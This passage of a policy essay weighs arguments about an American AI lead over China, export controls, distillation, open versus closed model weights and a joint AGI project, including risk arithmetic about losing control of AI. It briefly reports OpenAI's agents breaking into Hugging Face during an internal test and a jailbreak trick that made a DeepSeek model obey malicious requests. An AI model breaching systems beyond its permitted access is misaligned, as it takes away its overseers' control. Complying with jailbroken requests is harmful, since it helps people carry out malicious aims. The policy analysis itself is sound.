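Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take less care. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern misuse by customers and are weaker evidence about who would keep control of a much more capable system. Amodei wrote in September that CCP-linked projects would run alignment risks that American companies were "carefully preventing", but two months earlier OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

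The second claim is harder to support. It holds only if the leader knows roughly how far ahead it is, is willing to give up some of that lead, and can make its own companies do the same. Even if the United States is well ahead of China, a laboratory with an American competitor three weeks behind it has almost no time to slow down. A national lead therefore gives time for caution only if the companies agree to share it or the government makes them.

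It is also doubtful that a country in the lead would be willing to slow down. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably do so. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concludes from the policies they favour that their implicit answer is "the larger, the better". She thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological, because people who fear losing can always find another area in which China seems to be catching up.

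Anthropic's first scenario illustrates her point. In it, a growing American lead attracts allies and talent, which extend the lead further. The scenario mentions time to set rules and better prospects for talks with China, but nobody in it gives up part of the lead to slow down. Amodei's more recent proposals include slowing, and Anthropic has delayed a training run on its own, so the company may have changed its mind since May. But without a stated size of lead at which the United States would start giving some of it up, the second claim remains a hope about what future governments and executives will do.

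Aschenbrenner supports democracy partly because it keeps options open. He does not know what the right values are, so he wants societies to be able to experiment and correct their mistakes. But he thinks whoever controls superintelligence will be terribly tempted to crush opposition, and he relies on the American constitutional tradition to prevent that. Someone with less confidence in that tradition could use his reasoning to argue against letting any country get so far ahead.

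### How a country would widen its lead

Anthropic's main proposal is to restrict China's access to chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Developers need chips to train models, serve customers and run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. China can't yet make the best chips in quantity because it lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits and has trouble mass-producing the fast memory that AI chips use. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei would produce 4% as much computing performance as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

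The existing export controls have gaps. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives passed a bill to change this in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May, according to Anthropic. The US government also lets approved Chinese buyers purchase Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best, with a 25% surcharge, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. An American official described the quantities shipped by July as trivial.

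The next target is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. The developer sends the rival's model millions of requests through many accounts, often fraudulent ones, and gains some of the rival's abilities without paying for the research behind them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, including one of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba. Amodei told critics in July that distillation could not give China equal or better AI, but could bring it within a few months of the American frontier.

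The American developers Anthropic and OpenAI now defend against distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and using automated filters to spot attempts at extraction. Anthropic estimates from early evidence that this has cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI reports that its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both figures are the companies' own assessments, and ChinaTalk gives reasons to expect the defences to weaken. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. A customer who uses a model for programming has to see the code and the actions it takes, and a rival can train on those and check the code by running it. Programming, the ability these defences protect least, is also the most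 useful for automating AI research, so it may be where a lead matters most.

Protecting model weights matters for a similar reason, because a thief who copies them immediately has the whole model. Aschenbrenner fears that China could steal an automated AI researcher, run many copies of it and overtake the United States by being less cautious. A single theft could then erase a lead of any size. In 2024, he thought American laboratories were so poorly secured that China could easily steal their key algorithms too.

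In his September essay, Amodei predicted that restrictions on chips and distillation, if governments and companies carried them out well, would together slow China enough "to widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He expects AI to matter most geopolitically in those years. The quotation appears in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet relays an article from China's Global Times.

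The Institute for Progress estimates, according to ChinaTalk, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones. On past trends, this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese laboratories appear to recover about 6.5 months of that through distillation, which leaves a lead close to the one observed. Stopping distillation completely would therefore roughly double the lead, to the lower end of Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. Reaching the upper end would also require a larger advantage in compute. The estimate relies on scarce evidence about how much distillation helps, including DeepSeek's own experiments.

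Critics reply that the controls could shrink the lead over time by pushing China to make its own chips. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society, Graylin argues that restrictions have clearly accelerated Chinese alternatives, although he puts these one to two generations behind the best Western products. The blogger Scott Alexander answers in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, that China has pursued self-sufficiency for decades and would do so with or without access to American chips. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that China has avoided the H200 chip in order to develop its own industry, which supports his view. Alexander thinks China will take about a decade to catch up. If he is right, the controls would work for Amodei's three to five years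 even if they fail later.

Retaliation may be a more immediate problem. NDTV describes a truce in which China keeps supplying rare earths, metals needed for precision missiles and drones, in return for lower tariffs. Tighter controls could end that truce. American data centres also depend on many Chinese components, so a trade conflict could slow the American side too.

### How large the lead is

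Estimates of the American lead published in 2026 range from almost nothing to about nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. 80,000 Hours gives a gap of six and a half months across dozens of tests. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts it at several months or more. Graylin thinks the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three, despite the export controls. When Moonshot announced the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, Marcus, in *China has all but caught up*, considered it largely on a par with the best American models.

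| What is compared | American lead | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of publicly released models, average lag | about 7 months | ChinaTalk, from Epoch |
| The same, allowing for unreleased models | about 9 months | ChinaTalk |
| Capability of the best models in spring 2026 | 2 to 3 months | Graylin |
| Performance of the top models, Stanford AI Index | 2.7% | Hindustan Times |
| Compute available to the leading laboratories | 16 times | ChinaTalk, from the Institute for Progress |

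Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Epoch counts from public release, but American companies often hold back their strongest models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to correct for this. The gap also shrinks when a strong Chinese model appears and grows again with the next American release, so an observer writing just after a Chinese launch will see a smaller gap than Epoch's average. Graylin compares recent Chinese models with American ones at the moment of release, which probably explains some of the difference.

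A percentage gap in scores is difficult to convert into time. Two models that both score close to the maximum on a test will have similar scores even if one appeared a year earlier. Stanford's figure of 2.7% and Epoch's figure of seven months may therefore describe the same situation.

Graylin notes that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese in April 2026, and that recent Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to use as American ones. This is good evidence that China competes well for customers, but it doesn't show that Chinese models can do the most difficult tasks. The American advantage in compute, an input to AI development, looks much larger than the advantage in results because Chinese developers learn so much from American work.

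In Aschenbrenner's argument, how much the United States can slow down depends on the size of its lead. He wrote that a two-month lead leaves no margin for safety, so if Graylin is right about the gap, the country could not slow down at all. With a nine-month lead, it could take the six-month delay Aschenbrenner has in mind and still be slightly ahead.

### A lead in which capability, and how it becomes power

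In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei skips several steps between a better model and military domination. A country can lead in any one of benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics or factory automation without leading in the others. Military domination also requires finding minerals, building drones, training soldiers and moving equipment to the fighting. He thinks military advantage depends on a specific difference in what each side can do, such as an ability to attack weapons systems that the other side cannot detect or repair.

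Graylin makes a similar point about the US military, which he says can take more than 12 months to certify a model for national security work. He adds that planners of recent operations against Iran reportedly used a 20-month-old version of Claude. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a government to be able to field a new AI capability within weeks. If Graylin's figures are typical, an American lead of six or seven months could disappear before the armed forces could use it, particularly as he thinks Chinese agencies face shorter delays. These delays are at least as much a reason to speed up certification as a reason not to keep a lead.

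Anthropic partly accepts the criticism. It lists adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability as areas of competition alongside the intelligence of models, and warns that China could make up for weaker models by using them better. It still regards intelligence as the most important, because better models also speed up research on chips, materials and weapons. Aschenbrenner goes further and expects superintelligence to design and build whatever the leader lacks. The dispute therefore depends on how powerful the next systems will be. Factories and soldiers will matter more than a few months' lead if those systems resemble today's models with higher benchmark scores, but if they can automate research and industry, the leader could use them to acquire factories as well.

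### Whether seeking dominance provokes an attack

Trying to gain a large lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AI with general human-level ability, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman develop this into a general objection in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that the beliefs that motivate a race to superintelligence also imply that the race is self-defeating. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know it, each side has strong reason to attack before the other succeeds. They add that racing raises the risk of losing control of the AI and of concentrating so much power at home that democracy suffers. They conclude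 that both countries would do better to cooperate if each could trust the other to hold back.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will resort to sabotage rather than open war when a rival's AI project seems close to achieving dominance. The sabotage would start with covert cyberattacks and could go as far as strikes on data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and they think it could deter everybody from a bid for dominance, much as nuclear weapons deter a first strike. Only weeks earlier, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The two positions are compatible if winning means staying competitive, but not if it means the kind of dominance Aschenbrenner describes.

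Supporters of a lead can answer that China would need both the motive and the means to sabotage an American laboratory. Alexander thinks most Chinese leaders do not believe in superintelligence and plan to follow a year or two behind and to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. If so, they have little reason to risk a war over a laboratory. But they also have little reason to race for superintelligence, so the United States has less reason to fear that a rival will get there first. Aschenbrenner expects China to change its mind as AI improves. That would make his argument for a lead more urgent, but also make sabotage more likely.

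Anthropic describes an overwhelming American advantage as a deterrent to aggression. That may be true once the advantage exists, but the dangerous period is before then, when China could still prevent it. Openly widening the lead for three to five years would give China a long warning. The risk seems smaller if the leader wants a limited lead for safety and can show that it isn't preparing to disarm anyone, but Amodei's stated aim is a lead "as large as possible". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecommunications analyst quoted by Sputnik, finds it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation on pacing while trying to hold China back. Anthropic thinks China will negotiate more seriously with a country that is well ahead. However, the hotline for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed in September suggests that at least modest cooperation does not require a lead of a year or more.

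### Whether a lead is worth anything if control is lost

Bauschard sees another contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei fears AI systems that escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. If they obey nobody, as MIRI expects, it makes no difference which country builds them first.

Aschenbrenner answers that a lead matters because control is difficult, and only a country with time to spare can solve the problem. This is a good answer if the country uses the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader that races flat out is certain to finish first but has a 40% chance of losing control. If it uses its lead to work on safety, that chance falls to 10%, but a rival might overtake it. Suppose also that a rival's victory would be as bad as losing control. Racing gives a 60% chance of a good outcome. Using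 the lead for safety gives 90% multiplied by the chance of still finishing first, so it is the better choice as long as that chance is above two thirds. If a rival's victory would be less bad than losing control, the leader should accept an even greater risk of coming second.

With more pessimistic estimates, the lead hardly matters. If the extra time reduced the chance of losing control only from 95% to 90%, the leader should still use it if it had at least an even chance of staying ahead, but the chance of a good outcome would be at most 10%. A lead of a year or two is very valuable on Amodei's view of the danger, but no plausible lead over China is long enough for someone who expects the safety work to take decades.

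### What safety rules cost the leader

Politicians and companies often use the race as a reason not to regulate AI at all. Transformer traces this back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. But Alexander's calculation suggests that ordinary safety rules would cost very little. The American state laws and federal proposal debated in 2025 mostly required large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous capabilities. He estimated that the tests would cost $25 million, while training a future model would cost $25 billion or more. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. He allowed another 1% for later rules on outside audits and chip tracking.

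An American advantage of 10 times China's compute would then fall to about 9.8 times. To turn this into time, one can use Alexander's rule that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, and assume that each further multiplication of compute adds the same amount of time:

months of lead = c × log₁₀(compute ratio), with c between 12 and 24

The Institute for Progress figures give a slightly lower c, about 11. The table applies Alexander's range to his own examples and to one much more expensive set of rules. His figures for smuggling and chip sales are for compute added in 2026, so those rows show what would happen if the ratios persisted.

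| Change | American compute advantage | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | from 10 to 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days shorter |
| Safety rules double training costs | from 10 to 5 times | 4 to 7 months shorter |
| The US permits large sales of advanced chips | from 10 to about 2 times | 8 to 17 months shorter |
| The US stops chip smuggling | from 10 to 31 times | 6 to 12 months longer |

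Alexander concludes that anyone worried about China should care far more about chips than about safety rules, and he criticises Sacks for opposing safety regulation while working to loosen export controls. He also thinks some safety rules could lengthen the lead, because secure data centres keep out Chinese spies and chip tracking makes smuggling harder.

His estimate does not cover the pacing that Amodei now proposes. Each wait under Amodei's speed limit would delay a company by two to three months. If China carried on at the same speed, two such waits could use up four to six months, which is most of the lead on Epoch's measure. ChinaTalk doubts that China would keep up that speed, because Chinese laboratories learn from each American release. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese laboratories would have about six months' less material to copy, and the gap might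 hardly change. Amodei's rule would have this effect only if the companies also delayed public release. If they sold a model while waiting to use it in their own research, Chinese laboratories could keep learning from it during the wait.

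## The case for releasing model weights

Supporters of open weights want people to copy the best models, which a country that wants to keep its lead has to prevent. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy, and no company or government can switch it off, censor it or reserve it for favoured customers. Many people can also study the model and adapt it to purposes its developer never considered.

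Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was objecting to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. A regulator who wants such a guarantee must therefore restrict the public to a narrow service such as ChatGPT, without access to the model itself. People inside the company would still have the full model and could use it to build better ones. If AI became very powerful, they would gain a huge advantage over everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them. Howard expects such an imbalance to end in violence or subservience.

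He applies the logic of option value to laws instead of models. He argues that rules on development might be impossible to undo and that people will know more about AI later, so legislators should make choices that "preserve optionality in the future". In the meantime, he would regulate high-risk uses and require disclosure. Part of his case was that there was plenty of time, and he cited a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The events of 2026 make it much harder to assume there is plenty of time, but his worry about concentrated power becomes more urgent if powerful AI arrives sooner.

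Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar case in 2024, writing that "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it stops a few companies from holding all the power (Fortune, 2025). In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, he called for "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe.

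### What users gain

Customers of closed models can easily lose access. In June 2026, an export-control order restricted two of Anthropic's models by users' nationality. The company could not practically enforce this on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, The Next Web reports. Anyone who had built a product on them had to find a replacement. A developer can't switch off copies of published weights that other people hold, although a government could still forbid their use.

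Open weights also make it easier to leave a supplier. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* describes how Lindy, which sells an AI assistant, moved from Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet to the open DeepSeek V4 Flash to save money. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, cites research estimating that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved customers $25 billion.

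In July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations made the case for open weights to US policymakers in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, create competition, and let customers keep control of their data. They also argue that open weights improve safety, because more people can examine a model, find its faults and develop safeguards. Closed models, they say, can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and dependence on a few of them creates single points of failure.

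This last argument bears on whether researchers would learn anything from a pause. Howard points out that some methods, such as modifying a model's weights or studying its internal calculations, require full access to the model. Publishing the weights would let university researchers use the extra time for such work without needing a company's permission.

American supporters of open weights don't always have the same people's options in mind. Ramaswamy and Perault report that 80% of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones, and they fear that the United States will lose influence over the values and infrastructure of AI. But a user who downloads a Chinese model gains the same independence as one who downloads an American model. Ramaswamy and Perault are concerned with the influence of the American government and American companies, so their argument is partly the case for keeping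 a lead, applied to open models.

### What a release leaves out

People who have a model's weights can run it, study it and fine-tune it (train it a little further on new examples). They don't get the chips to run it, the data it learned from or the developer's next model. When Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer in August 2026, it did not release everything used to make the model, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026). Some developers also publish training code, descriptions of the data and evaluation methods. Without these, a user can adapt a model but would struggle to reproduce it.

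The user therefore gains a permanent right to a particular model, whose value falls as newer models appear. Anyone who wants to stay near the frontier still needs a developer willing to release another. Supporters recognise this, and the July letter also asks for wider access to compute and for shared datasets. Ramaswamy and Perault propose a national institute that would provide both at affordable prices. New York, California and Florida are already running or planning public computing projects.

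### Nobody can take a release back

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, which protects users but also removes the collective option of recalling a model that turns out to be dangerous. The signatories of the July letter concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

Supporters and critics of open release both see a conflict between it and government control, but they draw opposite conclusions. Ramaswamy and Perault argue that a law requiring developers to revoke a licence amounts to a ban on open source, since nobody can revoke an open-source licence. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that a law cannot both let anyone publish any model, whatever the government decides, and deal with catastrophic risks. If both are right, a government must choose between guaranteeing developers' freedom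 to publish and keeping the power to stop the most dangerous releases.

The June shutdown illustrates both sides. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said other companies' models had the same capability. But if the models that were shut down had been as dangerous as the order implied, being able to switch them off would have mattered a great deal.

Each release also limits what a later pause could achieve, because state risk, the danger from systems already in use, continues during a pause. A company can reduce that risk by withdrawing a closed model, but it cannot withdraw an open one. The most capable model ever published therefore sets a minimum level of risk that no later agreement can remove, although better defences may reduce it.

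A simple example shows the value of testing a model before releasing its weights. Suppose a new model has a 90% chance of being harmless, in which case releasing its weights brings a benefit of 20, and a 10% chance of having an undiscovered dangerous capability, in which case releasing them causes 150 of harm. Releasing the weights at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150, or 3. The developer could instead offer the model as a hosted service for six months while outsiders test it. This delay reduces the benefit of releasing a harmless model from 20 to 18. If the tests reveal whether the model is dangerous, the developer can release the weights only if it is harmless, and the expected value is 0.9 × 18, or 16.2.

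Waiting would still be better if the tests had more than a 12% chance of revealing the danger. It would not be better if someone else was at least 88% likely to publish an equally dangerous model in the meantime, because the harm would then occur anyway. Anyone arguing for immediate release therefore has to show that testing is nearly useless, that others will almost certainly publish something equivalent, or that the danger is much smaller than in this example.

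Howard would add that withholding can be irreversible too, if it gives a few companies power that nobody can later take from them. This danger is real, but it builds up over years, and governments have other ways to limit it, such as competition law. A company that withholds a model can still publish it next year. These differences favour waiting if the delay lasts months, but the case is less clear if the delay becomes a permanent policy.

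### How far open models are behind

Open models were once clearly weaker than the best closed ones. In July 2023, Howard judged the best open models comparable to the cheaper, second-tier commercial models, but not as good as GPT-4 or Claude. By July 2026, the Chinese open model Kimi K3 was approaching the performance of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

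China leads in open models and the United States in closed ones, so the gap between the two countries is a rough measure of the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models are, on average, about seven months behind the American frontier. However, some Chinese models are closed, and an average across many tests can hide a much longer or shorter gap in a particular skill.

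Supporters care how far open models lag behind closed ones because the lag determines how good the alternative to a closed model is. Customers can credibly threaten to leave a supplier if the open alternative is a few months behind, but much less credibly if it is three years behind. A short lag also weakens the case for restricting any single release, because people could soon get a similar model elsewhere.

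To critics, the lag is the time available for defence. Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model, an open model has it L months later, and defenders who start work at once need T months to protect people. If T is longer than L, the period of exposure is

exposure = T − L

A lag of seven months gives a software company enough time to repair a weakness that takes three months to fix, but a defence that takes two years would leave people exposed for 17 months. In its July statement on open weights, Anthropic worries that biology has this problem, because a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case.

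The safeguards on closed models must also work during the months before open models catch up, or the period of exposure starts earlier. If the leading companies slow down while developers of open models continue, that lag shrinks and defenders have less warning, although the open developers would also have less new material to distil.

### Why developers publish

If open weights protect people from powerful companies, it matters why those companies would publish them. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, study the decision with a model of a race in which each developer cares about its position relative to its best rival. A developer that opens its model gains from outside contributions and a better reputation, but its rivals also learn from what it has published. If aᵢ is 1 when developer i opens its model and 0 when it doesn't, its progress is

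μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σⱼ Δⱼᵢaⱼ

Here dᵢ is the progress developer i would make without any openness, δᵢ is what it gains from opening its own model, and Δⱼᵢ is what it gains if rival j opens. The sum covers all of developer i's rivals. The developer's payoff is its own progress minus that of its best rival.

A developer will therefore open its model only if doing so helps it at least as much as it helps its strongest rival. In an invented example, three developers have progress scores of 100, 90 and 60, and each would gain 5 by opening its model. The last developer has a reason to open its model, because that would add only 2 to the leader's score and narrow the gap between them from 40 to 37. The leader has a reason not to, because opening its model would add 12 to the second developer's score and cut its lead from 10 to 3.

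In a theoretical model by Mladenovic and colleagues, developers who are far behind generally have the most reason to break with a closed-source norm. Total progress would be greatest if all developers opened their AI models, as long as nobody is made worse off by another's openness, but the leader can still do better by staying closed. The analysis does not include harm from misuse, so more total progress is not necessarily safer. It also does not measure how much developers actually gain from publishing.

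*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) combines information about open models with data on how developers use them, and estimates that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Jamison and Yu think companies recover the rest through what they learn when others adapt their models, which improves the next generation and attracts more users. They describe the estimates as preliminary. Their method infers the long-term value of openness by assuming that companies choose it rationally, so if a company released a model for prestige or by mistake, the method could count this as expected future profit.

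Both explanations imply that a company may stop publishing when its position changes. Jamison and Yu cite earlier evidence that the incentive to publish may weaken as a model approaches the frontier. This is a problem for anyone who relies on companies to keep powerful AI widely available, because companies may stop publishing just when their models become powerful enough for access to matter.

### Openness that lasts while it suits the company

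A year after calling openness necessary, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", in a letter reproduced by VentureBeat. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark as a proprietary model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes this as a clean break with Llama, Meta's earlier family of open models, which had received a middling reaction.

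Four months later, Zuckerberg said that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. That day Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes as distilled from Muse. Meta also promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

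Zuckerberg's general argument changed less than Meta's practice. Meta may have had good safety reasons for holding back a stronger model, but The Star reports that it also wanted models it could charge for. A critic quoted by Chan and Ortutay (2026) says that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open.

Meta's changes of mind affected only future models, and people who had already downloaded Llama can still use it. An unreliable company therefore does less harm to users of open weights than to customers of a closed service, who could lose their current model as well as the next one. But after a few years without new releases, users of open weights would have to choose between an outdated model and a closed one.

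Other companies' positions also match their interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which compete with the services they sell. Five days later, Axios listed OpenAI among the signatories of the letter defending open weights. Nvidia, which published the letter, sells chips to people who run open models. This doesn't show that the companies' arguments are wrong, but it makes their promises about future behaviour less reliable than a licence that already exists.

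### Misuse

The main safety objection is that a developer can't supervise a model that runs on someone else's computer. Companies that offer closed models can refuse dangerous requests, monitor use and suspend accounts. Critics fear that users could retrain an open-weight model for harmful purposes and that its safeguards would "evaporate", as Just Security puts it. Anthropic accepts that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and says it has never advocated a ban on open weights. It thinks the danger comes from sufficiently capable models that nobody can monitor or withdraw.

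Supporters make three replies. The first is that openness should be judged by how much danger it adds to what closed models already make possible. Ramaswamy and Perault cite a US government review under President Biden that took this approach and recommended monitoring open models without restricting them. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* says that research the group cited to the White House found no evidence that open models were more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. This is reassuring about existing models but weaker evidence about future ones, because a model that can't do much damage won't do much even without safeguards.

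They also argue that defenders need access to models as good as the attackers'. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) says that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. This is plausible for software, where defenders can use a model to find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Anthropic doubts that this holds in every field and gives biology as a counterexample. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, Zuckerberg himself thinks broad access can deal with many cybersecurity problems but wants governments and other institutions to coordinate deployment where there are biological risks.

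The third reply is that closed models are dangerous too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal OpenAI test, did not involve open weights. The breach is good evidence against treating closed development as safe, but it also counts against Howard's claim that developing a model cannot itself be harmful. OpenAI could also at least stop its agents, which it could not have done if copies had been running on other people's machines.

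### Whether power follows the weights or the compute

Publishing a model's weights gives the same file to a student and to a company with a large data centre. The student may be able to run one copy, while the company can run thousands and use them to develop something better. If power comes mainly from compute, publication spreads a useful tool without changing who is most powerful, and may help those who already have the most chips.

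Anthropic takes this view of competition with China, and argues that it makes no difference whether an authoritarian government's models are open. The most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the army and security services. Publishing other models would not prevent this, nor would it stop an American company or government project from keeping its best system to itself.

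In 2023, Howard expected volunteers around the world to solve the compute problem by training models together on their gaming computers. Chinese companies have built good open models even though American laboratories have an estimated 16 times as much compute. This suggests that developers don't need equal compute to build a useful alternative, though many of the Chinese developers relied on distillation from closed models, and they are large companies rather than groups of volunteers.

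Open models can help balance power even when they are less capable than closed ones. They limit what closed suppliers can charge, and they let a small state run its public services without a foreign company's permission. They protect people much less well against someone who has a far more capable system and is prepared to use it against them to seize power.

### Between open and closed

Developers can keep some of the benefits of openness while delaying the irreversible step. The table shows what each arrangement gives up.

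| Arrangement | What users get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service only | Use of the model on the developer's terms | Monitor, change or withdraw it |
| Staged release | Access for testers, then customers, then everyone with the weights | Stop before the final stage |
| Delayed publication | The weights after a fixed period or once a newer model exists | Cancel publication if a danger appears |
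| A smaller open model | Full control of a weaker system | Keep the strongest model closed |
| Immediate full release | Full control of the strongest model | Publish improvements, but not recall that version |

Staged release goes back to at least 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full weights of the language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then published larger versions in steps over the year. Howard calls the decision to withhold them controversial. Meta combined two other arrangements in 2026. It first offered Muse Spark as a closed model, then published a smaller model and promised the weights of a larger one.

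The race model also allows partial openness, with each developer choosing any degree from fully closed to fully open. Mladenovic and colleagues show that at least one stable set of choices then always exists, in which no developer could do better by changing only its own degree of openness. When developers must choose all or nothing, the only stable sets may be mixed strategies, in which they choose partly at random. Intermediate arrangements are therefore easier to sustain in theory, but the stable choices are not necessarily safe.

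Anthropic wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Whether an open model is judged too dangerous would depend on the test results. Howard observed that an open model can never offer the same guarantees as an identical closed one, because anybody can fine-tune it. Testers would therefore also have to modify the model as a determined user might, and they could still miss methods discovered after publication.

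National rules would not stop a foreign developer from publishing an untested model. Anthropic concludes that testing would have to be global, and hopes that China would cooperate at least on biological risks because an attack would threaten China too. Until testing is global, a strict American rule might mainly change which country's models people download, as Ramaswamy and Perault fear. The rule would still be worthwhile if only American developers were near a dangerous capability, but much less so once others had reached it.

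Delayed publication fits the option-value argument best, because the developer learns from the model's use before deciding whether to publish. The right delay depends on how long defenders need, which may be weeks for software and years for biology. The policy also needs a credible promise to publish at the end. Otherwise, a company could extend every delay for commercial reasons and call it caution, and users would never get the independence the policy was meant to give them. Under Meta's new arrangement, an independent board approves the safety criteria for releases and reviews whether each release meets them. This guards against publishing too much, but the arrangement would also need a check on publishing too little.

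## The case for one joint project, and the case against it

Supporters of a joint project want a single organisation to build the most capable models. Like supporters of open weights, who want many people to hold capable models, they argue that their approach keeps options open. An organisation without competitors can stop for a year and still be first when it resumes. In the invented example from the first section, waiting was worth 50 to a developer with no rival and −10 to one with an even chance of losing the choice to a rival. A joint project tries to remove the rival so that the developer can gain by waiting.

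In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a laboratory that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work people do. The laboratory would first try to build models that were no more capable than the best of the day but provably safe. If that worked, it would slowly make them more capable. If its researchers could not show that a model was safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence.

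The laboratory could wait because its members would ban everyone else from training large models. The suggested limit, 10^24 FLOP, is the same as in MIRI's draft treaty. Members would also track advanced chips and deny them to countries that stayed outside. *Taking control* (2023), which adopts the proposal, says this worldwide cap would let MAGIC do its research without being drawn into a race. Merging laboratories would not achieve this by itself. If the American companies merged and nobody else accepted a limit, they would no longer be racing each other but would still be racing China.

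A ban with a laboratory inside it has one clear advantage over a ban alone, which is that researchers could keep testing safety methods on new models. A single project also means fewer separate chances for something to go wrong. If each of n independent projects has a probability p of losing control of its AI, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

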